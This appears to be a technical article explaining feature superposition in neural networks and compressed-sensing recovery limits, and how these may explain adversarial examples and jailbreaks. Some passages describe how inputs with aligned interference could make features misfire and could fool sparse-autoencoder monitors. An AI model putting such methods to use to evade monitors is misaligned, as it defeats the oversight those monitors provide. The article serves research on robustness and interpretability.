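# Adversarial inputs that overload features stored in superposition

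## Features, superposition and the need for sparsity

A neural network processes its input through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation vector, which the next layer uses to compute its own. In a language model, this vector may have several thousand entries, and it has to carry everything the later layers need about the text so far, such as which language it is in or whether a quotation is still open. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activation vectors. Networks appear to store far more features than an activation vector has entries by letting features share those entries, which is called superposition. Superposition works only while few features are active at once. An input that activates too many can make features appear active when they are absent from the input, and several research groups have proposed that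 some known attacks on neural networks succeed for this reason.

The standard account of features is linear. Write $d$ for the number of entries in the activation vector (the dimensions of the layer), $n$ for the number of features the layer stores, and $k$ for the number active on a given input. Each feature $j$ has a fixed direction $w_j$ of length one in the $d$-dimensional space. It also has a strength $a_j$, which depends on the input and is zero when the feature is silent. The activation vector is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its strength:

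$$h = a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + \dots + a_n w_n$$

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual reason for expecting this form, which is that most of a network's computation consists of linear operations, and these can easily pick out directions. The features can be complicated, nonlinear functions of the input, as long as the activation vector is a sum of their directions weighted by their strengths.

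With $n$ no larger than $d$, every feature could have a direction at right angles to all the others, and no feature would disturb another. But a $d$-dimensional space has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so once $n$ exceeds $d$ some of them must overlap. The inner product $w_i \cdot w_j$ measures the overlap: 0 for a right angle, 1 for identical directions, −1 for opposite ones. The largest absolute inner product among all pairs is the coherence of the set, $\mu$, and a classical result called the Welch bound limits how small it can be:

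$$\mu \geq \sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}}$$

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give two examples where we can count $n$ and $d$ directly. The image classifier ResNet-18 distinguishes 1,000 classes using a vector of 512 numbers. The language model Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) using a vector of 4,096. If the directions have unit length, the bound puts the coherence at 0.03 or more for the classifier and about 0.015 or more for the language model. Overlaps that small leave room for very many features. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if a linear map has to recover every feature.

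### Reading a feature back

The simplest readout of feature $j$ projects the activation vector onto that feature's direction. Substituting the sum for $h$ gives

$$w_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(w_i \cdot w_j)$$

Here $a_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, and the sum is the interference from every other active feature, each contributing in proportion to its strength and its overlap with $j$. Inactive features contribute nothing, so the sum has few terms on an input with small $k$. Those terms partly cancel because overlaps can be positive or negative.

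A network can clear away much of what remains with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks whose readout adds a constant $b_j$, the bias, before applying the ReLU:

$$\hat a_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot h + b_j)$$

If feature $j$ is inactive and the interference is negative, the ReLU correctly returns zero. If the interference is slightly positive, a negative bias can push it below zero, so the ReLU returns zero again. Suppose every overlap is either 0.01 or −0.01 and the bias is −0.2. Ten features at full strength can raise an inactive feature's projection to at most 0.1, which the bias lowers to −0.1, so the readout is zero. The bias also shrinks the readouts of active features, so a feature with strength 1 reads 0.8 without interference. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy,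 Jasper and colleagues, 2026) points out that rescaling can correct this shrinkage.

Whether superposition helps a network depends on how rarely features occur. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent five features in two dimensions. On dense inputs, the networks kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were equally important and each was active on only 5 per cent of inputs, the network stored all five, with their directions forming a regular pentagon.

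*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the simplest case, in which two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions. A purely linear readout never recovers more than half of either feature's variance. A ReLU readout errs only when both features are on, because they then cancel. If each is on independently with probability $p$, that happens with probability $p^2$, or one input in 10,000 when $p$ is 0.01. The loss is negligible when averaged over ordinary data, but someone who can choose the input can cause the error every time.

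### Three colours in a plane

Ivanitskiy and colleagues use colours to show what goes wrong when too many features are active. Red, green and blue are three features with strengths between 0 and 1, and the layer has only two dimensions. The directions stand 120 degrees apart:

$$w_R = (1, 0), \quad w_G = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad w_B = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

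Each pair overlaps by −1/2. The Welch bound for three directions in two dimensions is 1/2, so no other arrangement has a lower coherence. When only one colour is active, the readout is exact. Red at strength $t$ gives projections of $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$, and the ReLU sets the two negative projections to zero without a bias.

A dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) has the activation vector (1/3, 0). A medium salmon with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3) has the same vector, because its first coordinate is 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 and green and blue cancel in the second. Later layers receive identical numbers for the two colours, so they cannot distinguish them. When all three colours are fully on, their directions add up to (0, 0), so white has the same vector as black.

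Adding the same amount to all three strengths doesn't change the vector, so different colours can share one. A limit on $k$ removes this ambiguity. Among the colours that share a vector, exactly one has nonnegative strengths with at least one of them at zero, so it is the only candidate if at most two strengths may be nonzero. The layer then can't represent salmon or white, which use all three.

A simple readout can fail even when only one admissible colour fits the vector. For example, if red is active at strength 1 and green at 0.4, which the limit allows, green's projection is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. The ReLU returns zero, so green appears inactive. A readout that solved for the one admissible colour would get both strengths right. A misfire is an error of this kind or the reverse, in which an inactive feature appears active. Better readouts can prevent some misfires, but they cannot distinguish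 dark red from salmon, because both colours produce the same vector.

Such collisions occur in every layer with $n$ greater than $d$. Some combination of changes to the feature strengths always leaves the activation vector unchanged, so if an input has all $n$ features partly on, applying a small amount of that combination produces a different input with the same vector. Without sparsity, then, there are inputs that no readout can tell apart. The sparsity required depends on the readout, and the theory of sparse recovery gives the thresholds. Elhage and colleagues note that if all features are equally important and equally rare, the combination a network can fail to represent with the least increase in training loss is the one with every feature on together. Training therefore sacrifices inputs that ordinary data almost never contains, but an attacker can still use them.

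### Two ways to cause a misfire

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a fixed limit on the size of the change, so that a model misclassifies it. A person would still classify it correctly.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce output that its training or safeguards should prevent. Unlike an adversarial image, it does not have to resemble a harmless original.

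A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to express a model's activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. Ideally, each unit, or latent, corresponds to one feature, so SAEs could be used to monitor what a model represents.

The hypothesis is that an attacker can cause misfires by choosing inputs whose active features interfere more than the readout can tolerate, and that some adversarial examples and jailbreaks work this way. SAE monitors may also be vulnerable, since many of them compute their latents with a linear map and a threshold. Elhage and colleagues raised the connection to adversarial examples in 2022 but declined to speculate about how much of the phenomenon superposition explains. Gorton and Lewis (2025) went further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggesting that superposition may be the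 primary cause. They argue that a negative bias protects a feature only while the total interference stays bounded, and that an attacker can slightly activate many other features, each harmless alone, until their combined contribution to one target feature exceeds the bias. Stevinson and colleagues make the narrower claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

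The hypothesis has two forms that require different evidence. In dense overload, the attacker activates more features than the readout can separate, and the choice of features hardly matters. In aligned interference, the attacker needs only a modest number of features, chosen because their overlaps with one target all shift it in the same direction.

Active features can interfere far more with a silent feature when they are chosen to do so than when they are random. In a layer of 10,000 dimensions, the smallest possible overlaps for a very large set of features are about ±0.01. Suppose the overlaps are this size and the bias is still −0.2. Thirty random features at full strength then typically disturb a silent feature by about 0.05. If the signs of the overlaps are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, a silent feature misfires about three times in 100,000. If the thirty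 are instead chosen so that they all overlap positively with one target, the interference on that target is 0.3, and it reads 0.1 although its own feature is absent. Random features also cause frequent misfires when $k$ is much larger. With 400 active features, the typical interference is as large as the bias, and around 15 per cent of silent features misfire.

Under a typical-case guarantee, a readout works for almost all sets of $k$ active features, so it very likely works for thirty features picked at random but may fail for thirty chosen by an adversary. Under a worst-case guarantee, it works for every set of $k$. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove both kinds of guarantee for the ReLU readout, and the worst-case ones allow far fewer active features.

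Dense overload should therefore activate an unusually large number of features and cause misfires scattered across unrelated properties. Aligned interference can occur with a normal number of active features, so a defence that only counts them could miss it. However, the attacker must know the overlaps or have a search procedure that finds them. The attack that Gorton and Lewis describe combines both forms, with many weak activations all pushing in the same direction. Finding more active features under attack does not by itself show which form caused the damage.

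### Are real features linear and sparse?

All of this follows algebraically if features are directions and few of them are active at a time. Whether trained networks satisfy these assumptions is an empirical question.

The evidence that models represent features as directions in activation space is good but incomplete. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) collects studies in which linear classifiers trained on activations found single directions for sentiment, truthfulness or refusal, and in which pushing activations along those directions changed the model's behaviour to match. But it calls the strong claim that every feature is a single direction "almost certainly false".

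The best-known exceptions are features that lie along curves. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in circles inside GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for calendar arithmetic. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text along a low-dimensional curve.

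Researchers disagree about how much the curvature matters. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the stretches between days on the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B mean anything. Mentioning a clock time moved a day's representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and natural text did not fill the gaps. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compares numbers largely through linear representations, even though curved ones are present.

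In a broader test that supports the same conclusion, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026, *How to track your tangent space*) split the activation vectors of three language models into a roughly linear part and a curved part, then checked how well an interpretability tool could recover known content from each. Most of the recoverable content was in the linear part. Arithmetic was an exception. In OLMo-2 7B, the tool recovered intermediate results better from the curved part than from the whole vector. The split is a heuristic, but the results suggest that the linear model is a fair approximation for much of what these networks represent and a poor one for some numerical tasks.

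Treating interference purely as noise is also a simplification. When features tend to occur together, a network can arrange their directions so that each one's leakage supports the others. Prieto and colleagues, in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), found that their models reconstructed some features better when they appeared with the features they usually occur with than when they appeared alone. A large overlap between two features therefore doesn't by itself indicate a weakness.

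Some SAE latents are not sparse and fire on 10 to 50 per cent of all tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE training had produced these dense latents by accident. They deleted the part of Gemma 2 2B's activations that the dense latents spanned and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. Deleting the part spanned by a comparable set of sparse latents had no such effect, so the density comes from the model. Several of the dense latents track things that are relevant at every token, such as position in the sentence or how uncertain the next word is. A feature that is nearly always on adds interference to nearly every input. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, other features' directions moved away from a feature that was active more often. If the same happens in language models, dense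 features cause less interference than their frequency suggests.

Nobody can yet count $k$ directly in a language model. As *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) stresses, the true features are known only in toy models, where the experimenter defines them. Researchers instead use L0, the number of SAE latents active on an input. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows one way L0 can differ from $k$: an SAE may represent a single curved feature with many latents, each covering a short stretch of it. A rise in L0 under attack can therefore mean that more features are active, or only that the SAE is using more latents to describe the same ones.

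## The Donoho–Tanner phase transition in sparse recovery

Compressed sensing is the study of how to reconstruct a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a much shorter list of measurements. It can shorten medical scans, because an image with a sparse description needs fewer readings than it has pixels. The algebra is that of superposition, in matrix form:

$$h = Wa$$

The columns of $W$ are the $n$ feature directions, and $a$ lists their strengths, of which only $k$ are nonzero. Each of the $d$ entries of $h$ is one measurement, a weighted sum of the strengths. The task is to recover $a$ from $W$ and $h$, using sparsity to rule out the other vectors that also produce $h$.

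Donoho and Tanner (2005), in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*, point out that $d = 2k+1$ random measurements determine a $k$-sparse vector uniquely. In principle, a layer of 4,096 dimensions could therefore hold 2,047 active features without ambiguity. But finding them generally means trying sets of columns until one fits, and there are more than $10^{1000}$ ways to choose even 400 features out of 65,536.

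### Basis pursuit

Basis pursuit replaces the search with an optimisation that a computer can finish. Among all vectors that match the measurements, it picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_j |a_j| \quad \text{subject to} \quad Wa = h$$

Splitting each strength into a positive and a negative part, $a_j = u_j - v_j$ with $u_j, v_j \geq 0$, makes this a linear programme, in which both the quantity to minimise, $\sum_j (u_j + v_j)$, and the constraints are linear. If the strengths cannot be negative, no split is needed, and the programme is to minimise $\sum_j a_j$ subject to $Wa = h$ and $a \geq 0$. For the three colours in a plane, this version always picks the candidate with at least one colour at zero.

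Whether basis pursuit returns the true vector depends mainly on the ratio of measurements to unknowns, $d/n$, and the ratio of active features to measurements, $k/d$. If we draw a large random $W$ for many combinations of these ratios and plot how often recovery succeeds, a curve separates a region where basis pursuit almost always succeeds from one where it almost always fails. The abrupt change between the two regions is called the Donoho–Tanner phase transition. As $k$ rises in a layer of fixed size, recovery goes from almost always succeeding to almost always failing within a narrow range of $k$.

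### Faces that survive a projection

The collapse has a geometric cause, which we can show with three features in two dimensions. In this example, the features' directions are at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, and their strengths can be positive or negative. The strength vectors whose absolute values sum to at most 1 fill an octahedron with six corners and twelve edges. If we scale the strengths so that this sum is exactly 1, a vector with one active feature is at a corner and a vector with two active features is on an edge.

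Multiplying by $W$ flattens the octahedron onto the plane. Its corners land on the three directions and their opposites, forming a regular hexagon. All six corners are still corners, but only six of the twelve edges become sides of the hexagon. The other six run through its interior.

One of the lost edges joins features 1 and 3. If both are active at strength 1, the activation vector is $w_1 + w_3 = w_2$, the same vector that feature 2 produces alone at strength 1. The strengths sum to 2 in the first case and 1 in the second, so basis pursuit returns feature 2 as active and the other two as inactive, which is wrong about all three. A surviving edge joins features 1 and 2, so basis pursuit recovers them correctly at any positive strengths.

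In $n$ dimensions, the octahedron becomes the cross-polytope, with $2n$ corners, and $k$ active features with given signs correspond to a face with $k$ corners. The argument has two halves:

- If the face is still a face after the projection, each point on it is a weighted average of the polytope's corners in only one way. Any other code for $h$ must have a larger sum, so basis pursuit returns the true one.
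- If the face has sunk into the interior, there is room to stretch $h$ by a small factor $1+\varepsilon$ without leaving the projected polytope. The stretched vector then has a code whose sum is at most 1. Dividing that code by $1+\varepsilon$ gives a code for $h$ itself with a sum below 1, and basis pursuit prefers it to the true one.

Recovery therefore depends on which features are active and on their signs, but not on how strong they are. An attacker gains nothing by making an active feature stronger if the readout uses exact basis pursuit. If the readout is a simple projection, interference grows in proportion to feature strength.

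For non-negative strengths, a simplex replaces the cross-polytope. It has $n$ corners instead of $2n$ (for three features it is a triangle). The only alternatives to a code are then other non-negative codes, so more faces remain faces after projection.

Donoho and Tanner (2009), in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, state that for a fixed matrix with columns in general position, the fraction of sparse problems that basis pursuit solves is the number of faces after projection divided by the number before. For pairs of features in the hexagon, this fraction is 6/12.

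Donoho (2006), in *High-Dimensional Centrally Symmetric Polytopes with Neighborliness Proportional to Dimension*, studied these counts for large cross-polytopes under random projection. Geometers already had an exact formula for the expected number of lost faces when the entries of $W$ are independent Gaussians. The formula is a sum of products, each multiplying a face count by two kinds of angle, and every factor grows or shrinks exponentially with $n$. The threshold is the value of $k/d$ at which the growth first balances the decay. The change is abrupt because a slightly smaller $k$ makes the expected number of lost faces exponentially small.

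### Almost every set, or every set

Successful recovery can mean two things here, and the difference matters a great deal for attacks. Below the weak threshold, the fraction of faces lost in the projection goes to zero as the problem grows, so basis pursuit recovers almost every set of $k$ active features. This is a typical-case guarantee. Below the strong threshold, the expected number of lost faces goes to zero, so with overwhelming probability basis pursuit recovers every such set, which is a worst-case guarantee.

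The table gives both thresholds as values of $k/d$. Donoho and Tanner published the values for $d/n = 1/2$ and the strong limits as $d/n$ approaches 1. The values for $d/n = 1/16$ are numerical solutions of the equations that define the thresholds.

| $d/n$ | Strengths | Almost every set (weak) | Every set (strong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | Non-negative | 1 | 0.368 |
| Near 1 | Signed | 1 | 0.169 |
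| 1/2 | Non-negative | 0.558 | 0.134 |
| 1/2 | Signed | 0.385 | 0.089 |
| 1/16 | Non-negative | 0.203 | 0.052 |
| 1/16 | Signed | 0.164 | 0.043 |

For networks, small $d/n$ is the relevant end of the table. There Donoho and Tanner proved simple asymptotic formulas. For signed strengths they are

$$k_{\text{weak}} \approx \frac{d}{2\ln(n/d)}, \qquad k_{\text{strong}} \approx \frac{d}{2e\,\ln\!\left(n/(d\sqrt{\pi})\right)}$$

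For non-negative strengths, the weak formula is the same, and the strong formula has $2\sqrt\pi$ in place of $\sqrt\pi$. As $d/n$ shrinks, the constant inside the logarithm becomes negligible, and the strong formula simplifies to $d/(2e\ln(n/d))$. In that limit, protecting every set of features instead of almost every set lowers the permitted $k$ by a factor of $e$, about 2.7.

If a layer with $d = 4{,}096$, the width of Llama 3 8B, stores $n = 65{,}536$ features, the full equations give a weak threshold of about 670 active features for signed strengths and 830 for non-negative ones. The corresponding strong thresholds are about 180 and 210.

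The short formulas give 739 for the weak threshold and 272 for the strong one. The weak estimate is 10 per cent too high for signed strengths and 11 per cent too low for non-negative ones, which is tolerable, but the strong estimate is too high by half for signed strengths. Keeping the $\sqrt\pi$ raises it to 342, which is even worse at this size, because that formula approaches the true threshold slowly from above. Requiring a worst-case guarantee lowers the true threshold by a factor of nearly four here. All of these numbers depend on a guess about $n$, but they are not very sensitive to it. With sixteen times as many features, the weak formula still allows about 370.

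When between 180 and 670 features are active, random testing would find almost no failures. Some sets of features in this range do fail, and above the strong threshold their expected number grows without limit as the problem grows, but they remain a vanishing fraction of all sets. Donoho and Tanner therefore called the strong threshold "simply not empirically observable" and treated the weak one as the quantity that matters in practice. That is reasonable for an engineer whose signals are not chosen to make the scanner fail, but an adversary looks for the sets that random testing misses.

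The same paper considers an adversary in an application to error-correcting codes. A sender adds redundancy to a message, and an opponent who knows both the message and the code chooses which entries to corrupt and by how much. If the number of corrupted entries is below the strong threshold, basis pursuit identifies the errors exactly and the receiver can subtract them. Above the threshold, the proof doesn't guarantee recovery against every choice of errors. This doesn't imply that an opponent can easily find a set of entries for which recovery fails, or that any real input to a network activates a corresponding set of features.

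### How general the threshold is

The proofs behind these numbers assume a matrix with Gaussian entries, which no trained network has. Donoho and Tanner tested how much that matters by solving 2,948,000 optimisation problems, with $n$ between 200 and 1,600. Their matrices included random zeros and ones, randomly chosen rows of a Fourier-type transform, and matrices made almost entirely of zeros. For each kind, they recorded the $k/d$ at which half the attempts succeeded. The resulting curves nearly matched the Gaussian prediction.

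Statistical tests detected differences at finite sizes, mostly for the sparsest matrices, whose columns are sometimes linearly dependent when $d$ is small. The differences shrank as $n$ grew, and the authors concluded that the thresholds agree exactly only in the limit.

The width of the transition in the experiments also shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. If these measurements carry over to the example layer, the success rate drops from 90 to 10 per cent as the number of active features rises by about 27, at around 670, which is a narrow range compared with the uncertainty about $n$.

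A proof for a broad class of matrices came from Bayati, Lelarge and Montanari (2012), in *Universality in polytope phase transitions and message passing algorithms*. It covers the weak threshold for signed strengths when the entries of $W$ are independent, have mean zero and equal variance, rarely take extreme values, and include a Gaussian component, which may be arbitrarily small. The paper also gives the threshold in closed form. With $\phi$ for the standard normal density and $\Phi$ for its cumulative distribution, each positive $\alpha$ gives one point on the curve:

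$$\frac dn = \frac{2\phi(\alpha)}{\alpha + 2\left(\phi(\alpha) - \alpha\Phi(-\alpha)\right)}, \qquad \frac kd = 1 - \frac{\alpha\,\Phi(-\alpha)}{\phi(\alpha)}$$

Setting $\alpha = 1.94$, for example, gives $d/n = 0.062$ and $k/d = 0.164$, close to the example layer.

Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues (2013), in *Living on the edge*, explained why such transitions appear in many other problems too. Their argument starts from two sets of changes to the strengths. The null space of $W$ contains the changes that leave the activation vector the same, and the descent cone contains the directions in which the sum of absolute values does not at first increase. Basis pursuit succeeds exactly when the two sets share only the zero vector, because any other shared change would lead to a different code with the same activation vector and a sum of absolute values no larger than the true code's.

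The null space has $n - d$ dimensions and, for a Gaussian matrix, a random orientation. If the descent cone were a subspace of dimension $s$, the two would typically meet only at zero when $(n-d) + s \leq n$, or $s \leq d$. Amelunxen and colleagues proved that a cone behaves almost like a subspace whose dimension is the cone's statistical dimension, defined as the average squared length of a standard Gaussian vector after projection onto the cone. Recovery switches from failure to success as $d$ increases past the statistical dimension of the descent cone, over a range of order $\sqrt n$. The same holds for other convex penalties, including the one engineers use to recover low-rank matrices.

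The theorem bounds the width of the transition only loosely. For $n = 65{,}536$ and a 1 per cent chance of error, its margin is about 1,770 measurements on either side, far more than the experiments suggest. The theorem also assumes that the vector is fixed before the matrix is drawn. An attacker chooses the features after the directions are set, so this result is also a typical-case guarantee.

### What noise does to the boundary

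So far the measurements have been exact. When they contain noise, no method can recover the strengths exactly, and the useful question is how much the noise grows on the way through. *The Noise-Sensitivity Phase Transition in Compressed Sensing* by Donoho, Maleki and Montanari (2010) studies a version of basis pursuit that tolerates a mismatch with the measurements:

$$\text{minimise } \tfrac12\lVert h - Wa\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |a_j|$$

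The parameter $\lambda$ sets how much mismatch to accept in return for a smaller sum. With Gaussian noise and the best choice of $\lambda$, the boundary is the same as without noise. Below the weak threshold, the squared error is at most a fixed multiple of the noise variance for any distribution of strengths, but no such multiple exists above the threshold.

The multiple rises steeply near the boundary. For signed strengths in the example layer, by the paper's formula, the worst squared error in the strengths is about 1.4 times the squared length of the noise when 335 features are active (half the threshold), 11 times at 600 features, and 37 times at 650. A noisy layer would therefore decline gradually and become unreliable well before the noise-free limit, instead of collapsing suddenly.

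Donoho and colleagues derived this with a method they describe as not yet rigorous, and supported the result with extensive simulations. They also cite Xu and Hassibi, who found the same boundary for vectors that are only approximately sparse, with many tiny entries instead of exact zeros. The figures of 1.4 and 11 do not limit the damage an attacker can do, because the calculation assumes Gaussian noise with no preferred direction, while an attacker can choose the direction of a perturbation.

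### Does the threshold apply to networks?

The theory applies only loosely to neural networks. It shows that superposition has definite limits, and that the worst-case limit is several times tighter than the typical one. The figure of 670 features was not measured in any network, and several of the assumptions behind it fail in neural networks.

Learned directions are not random, because training places them according to which features matter and which occur together. This could raise or lower the threshold. The matrices in the universality experiments all had what Donoho and Tanner describe as a certain "orthogonality" or "weak independence", and a matrix without it can behave quite differently. In the extreme case where every entry of $W$ is 1, recovery shows no useful transition.

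Training could also arrange the directions better than chance, but for signed strengths there is a ceiling on how much this helps. Linial and Novik (2006), in *How neighborly can a centrally symmetric polytope be?*, proved that no choice of directions gives a worst-case limit of higher order than

$$\frac{d}{1 + \ln(n/d)}$$

Random directions already achieve this order, so the best possible training could improve on them only by a constant factor.

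More active features can be recovered when their strengths are non-negative. In a family of shapes called cyclic polytopes, every set of up to $d/2$ corners spans a face, however many corners there are. That would allow about 2,000 active features in the example layer. But neighbouring directions nearly coincide (in one standard arrangement they would overlap by 0.99), so a little noise would confuse one feature with the next. A network seems unlikely to learn such an arrangement.

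The weak threshold also counts every set of $k$ features equally, but text and images activate features in related groups, so a typical input is not a typical set in the theorem's sense. Prieto and colleagues found that, in their models, features that occur together have directions that interfere constructively. If this holds more generally, the features in ordinary inputs may be easier to recover than the threshold suggests. Unusual combinations may be harder to recover, and an attacker can produce them.

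A more basic problem is that the later layers of a network do not run basis pursuit. A layer typically makes a single pass, like the ReLU readout, whereas basis pursuit compares whole codes and needs many steps to find the best one. Donoho and Tanner report that other recovery algorithms also show abrupt transitions, each at a different point. A network's readout should therefore have its own threshold, and there is no reason to expect it at 670.

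Some recovery algorithms resemble a stack of layers. The one that Donoho and colleagues analyse alternates matrix multiplications with a thresholding step that sets small values to zero. A deep network could in principle spread several such rounds over successive layers and come closer to basis pursuit than a single layer can, though whether trained networks do this is conjecture.

Other readouts could exceed 670. An exhaustive search can succeed where basis pursuit fails, but it requires an infeasible amount of computation. Even better algorithms cannot remove the limit altogether. According to *Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (2011), many kinds of random signal have a ratio of measurements to unknowns below which the probability of error approaches one for every pair of encoder and decoder.

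### A different transition in toy models

Research on superposition also describes phase changes, which are easy to confuse with the Donoho–Tanner transition. They happen during training and concern which features a network stores. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the ReLU model of Elhage and colleagues on 10,000 equally important features, with an average of 50 active per input, and varied the number of dimensions. Narrow networks stored some features and gave the rest almost no direction, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. The share of stored features rose continuously with the layer's width until the network stored all 10,000.

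A comparison of costs explains where that happens. Write $\bar k$ for the average number of active features. Dropping a feature adds an error proportional to $\bar k/n$, whatever the width. Storing it adds interference, with an error that for large, sparse systems is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\bar k^2}{nd}\,\ln\frac{n}{\bar k}$$

The two costs are comparable when $d$ is of order $\bar k \ln(n/\bar k)$, and a wider layer does better to store everything.

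Guo and colleagues point out that this is the same scaling as in compressed sensing. Drawing on Ivanitskiy and colleagues, they suggest that the width below which a single thresholding step can no longer decode a fixed set of directions is also the width below which training no longer leads the model to store every feature. The two widths agree only up to a constant factor, and the transitions are different. In the Donoho–Tanner setting, the directions are fixed and the probability of recovering a random set of features drops from nearly one to nearly zero, whereas in the toy models the directions change and the fraction of stored features rises smoothly to one.

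## How many active features a simple readout can tolerate

The ReLU readout tolerates fewer active features than basis pursuit because it makes only one pass. Its limit also depends far more on whether the active features are random or an attacker picks them.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse this readout for features that are either on, with strength 1, or off, with strength 0. They allow only these two strengths because, if strengths could be arbitrarily small, no bias could remove the interference and still let the weakest features through. The readout succeeds on an input if its output is positive for every active feature and zero for every inactive one, even if it gets some strengths wrong.

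### Randomly chosen features

Suppose each of the $n$ features is active independently with probability $k/n$, so $k$ are active on average. Suppose also that the directions have unit length and form a tight frame, meaning they cover the space evenly. Then the squared overlaps of one direction with all $n$ directions, including itself, add up to $n/d$. Since only a fraction $k/n$ of the features is active on average, the interference on any one feature has a variance of at most $k/d$ and a typical size of about $\sqrt{k/d}$.

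The paper sets the bias to $-1/2$ plus a small correction that cancels the average interference. A feature then misfires only if its interference strays from the average by 1/2 or more. All $n$ features have to avoid this at once, and the largest of $n$ such deviations is about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ times the typical one. The readout therefore works as long as

$$\sqrt{\frac kd}\,\sqrt{2\ln n} < \frac12, \qquad\text{or}\qquad k < \frac{d}{8\ln n}$$

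The theorem makes this precise. The readout succeeds with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ if

$$k \leq d\left(\frac{1}{8\ln(2n/\varepsilon)} - \frac{\mu}{6}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the coherence. If $\mu$ is much smaller than $1/\ln n$, the second term hardly matters, and the layer tolerates a number of active features of order $d/\ln n$.

The guarantee is weak for layers of realistic size. With $d = 4{,}096$, $n = 65{,}536$ and a 1 per cent chance of failure, a tight frame at the Welch bound would be safe for about 21 active features. Random directions have a coherence near 0.1 at this size, which makes the right-hand side negative, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them.

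*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a sharper answer for random Gaussian directions. Given the length of the activation vector, the projections onto silent features are exactly independent normal variables with a standard deviation close to $\sqrt{k/d}$. For a threshold of 1/2, the paper proves that, in the limit of large $k$ and $n/k$, the readout almost always succeeds if $d$ is slightly larger than $8k\ln n$ and almost always fails if $d$ is slightly smaller. The rough argument also gave $8k\ln n$.

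### Features chosen by an attacker

For the worst case, Ivanitskiy and colleagues found an exact criterion that takes only a few steps to prove. For feature $i$, let $P_k$ be the sum of the $k$ largest positive overlaps between its direction and the others, and let $N_{k-1}$ be the sum of the $k-1$ largest negative overlaps, counted as positive numbers. (If there are fewer overlaps of one sign, the sum includes all of them.) The readout can handle every set of up to $k$ active features exactly when, for every $i$,

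$$P_k + N_{k-1} < \lVert w_i \rVert^2$$

1. When feature $i$ is silent, up to $k$ others can be active. The most damaging choice is the $k$ features with the largest positive overlaps, which raises the projection to $P_k$. The output stays at zero only if $P_k + b_i \leq 0$.
2. When feature $i$ is active, at most $k-1$ others can be. The most damaging choice lowers the projection to $\lVert w_i \rVert^2 - N_{k-1}$. The output is positive only if $\lVert w_i \rVert^2 - N_{k-1} + b_i > 0$.
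3. Both conditions hold if $-b_i$ is at least $P_k$ and less than $\lVert w_i \rVert^2 - N_{k-1}$. There is room for such a number only if $P_k + N_{k-1} < \lVert w_i \rVert^2$.
4. Conversely, if the inequality holds for every feature, then setting each $b_i = -P_k$ satisfies both conditions.

Anyone who knows the directions can check this by sorting each feature's overlaps. The corresponding condition for basis pursuit is hard to verify for a given matrix.

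The square root of $d$ also comes from this criterion. With unit directions, each of the $2k-1$ overlaps in the sum is at most $\mu$, so the readout is safe if $(2k-1)\mu < 1$. By the Welch bound, $\mu$ is at least about $1/\sqrt d$ when $n$ is much larger than $d$, so this argument can guarantee a safe readout for at most about $\sqrt d/2$ active features.

For Gaussian directions, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 90 per cent, the true worst-case limit is at least of order $\sqrt{d/\ln n}$ and at most about $3.4\sqrt d$. At $d = 4{,}096$ and $n = 65{,}536$, these bounds are 3 and 215.

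### Fifty features in 25 dimensions

The limit is exact for an equiangular tight frame, a tight frame in which all pairs of directions have the same absolute overlap. Such frames reach the Welch bound. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate their theory with one that has 50 directions in 25 dimensions, so every overlap is $1/7$ or $-1/7$:

$$\mu = \sqrt{\frac{50-25}{25\cdot 49}} = \frac17$$

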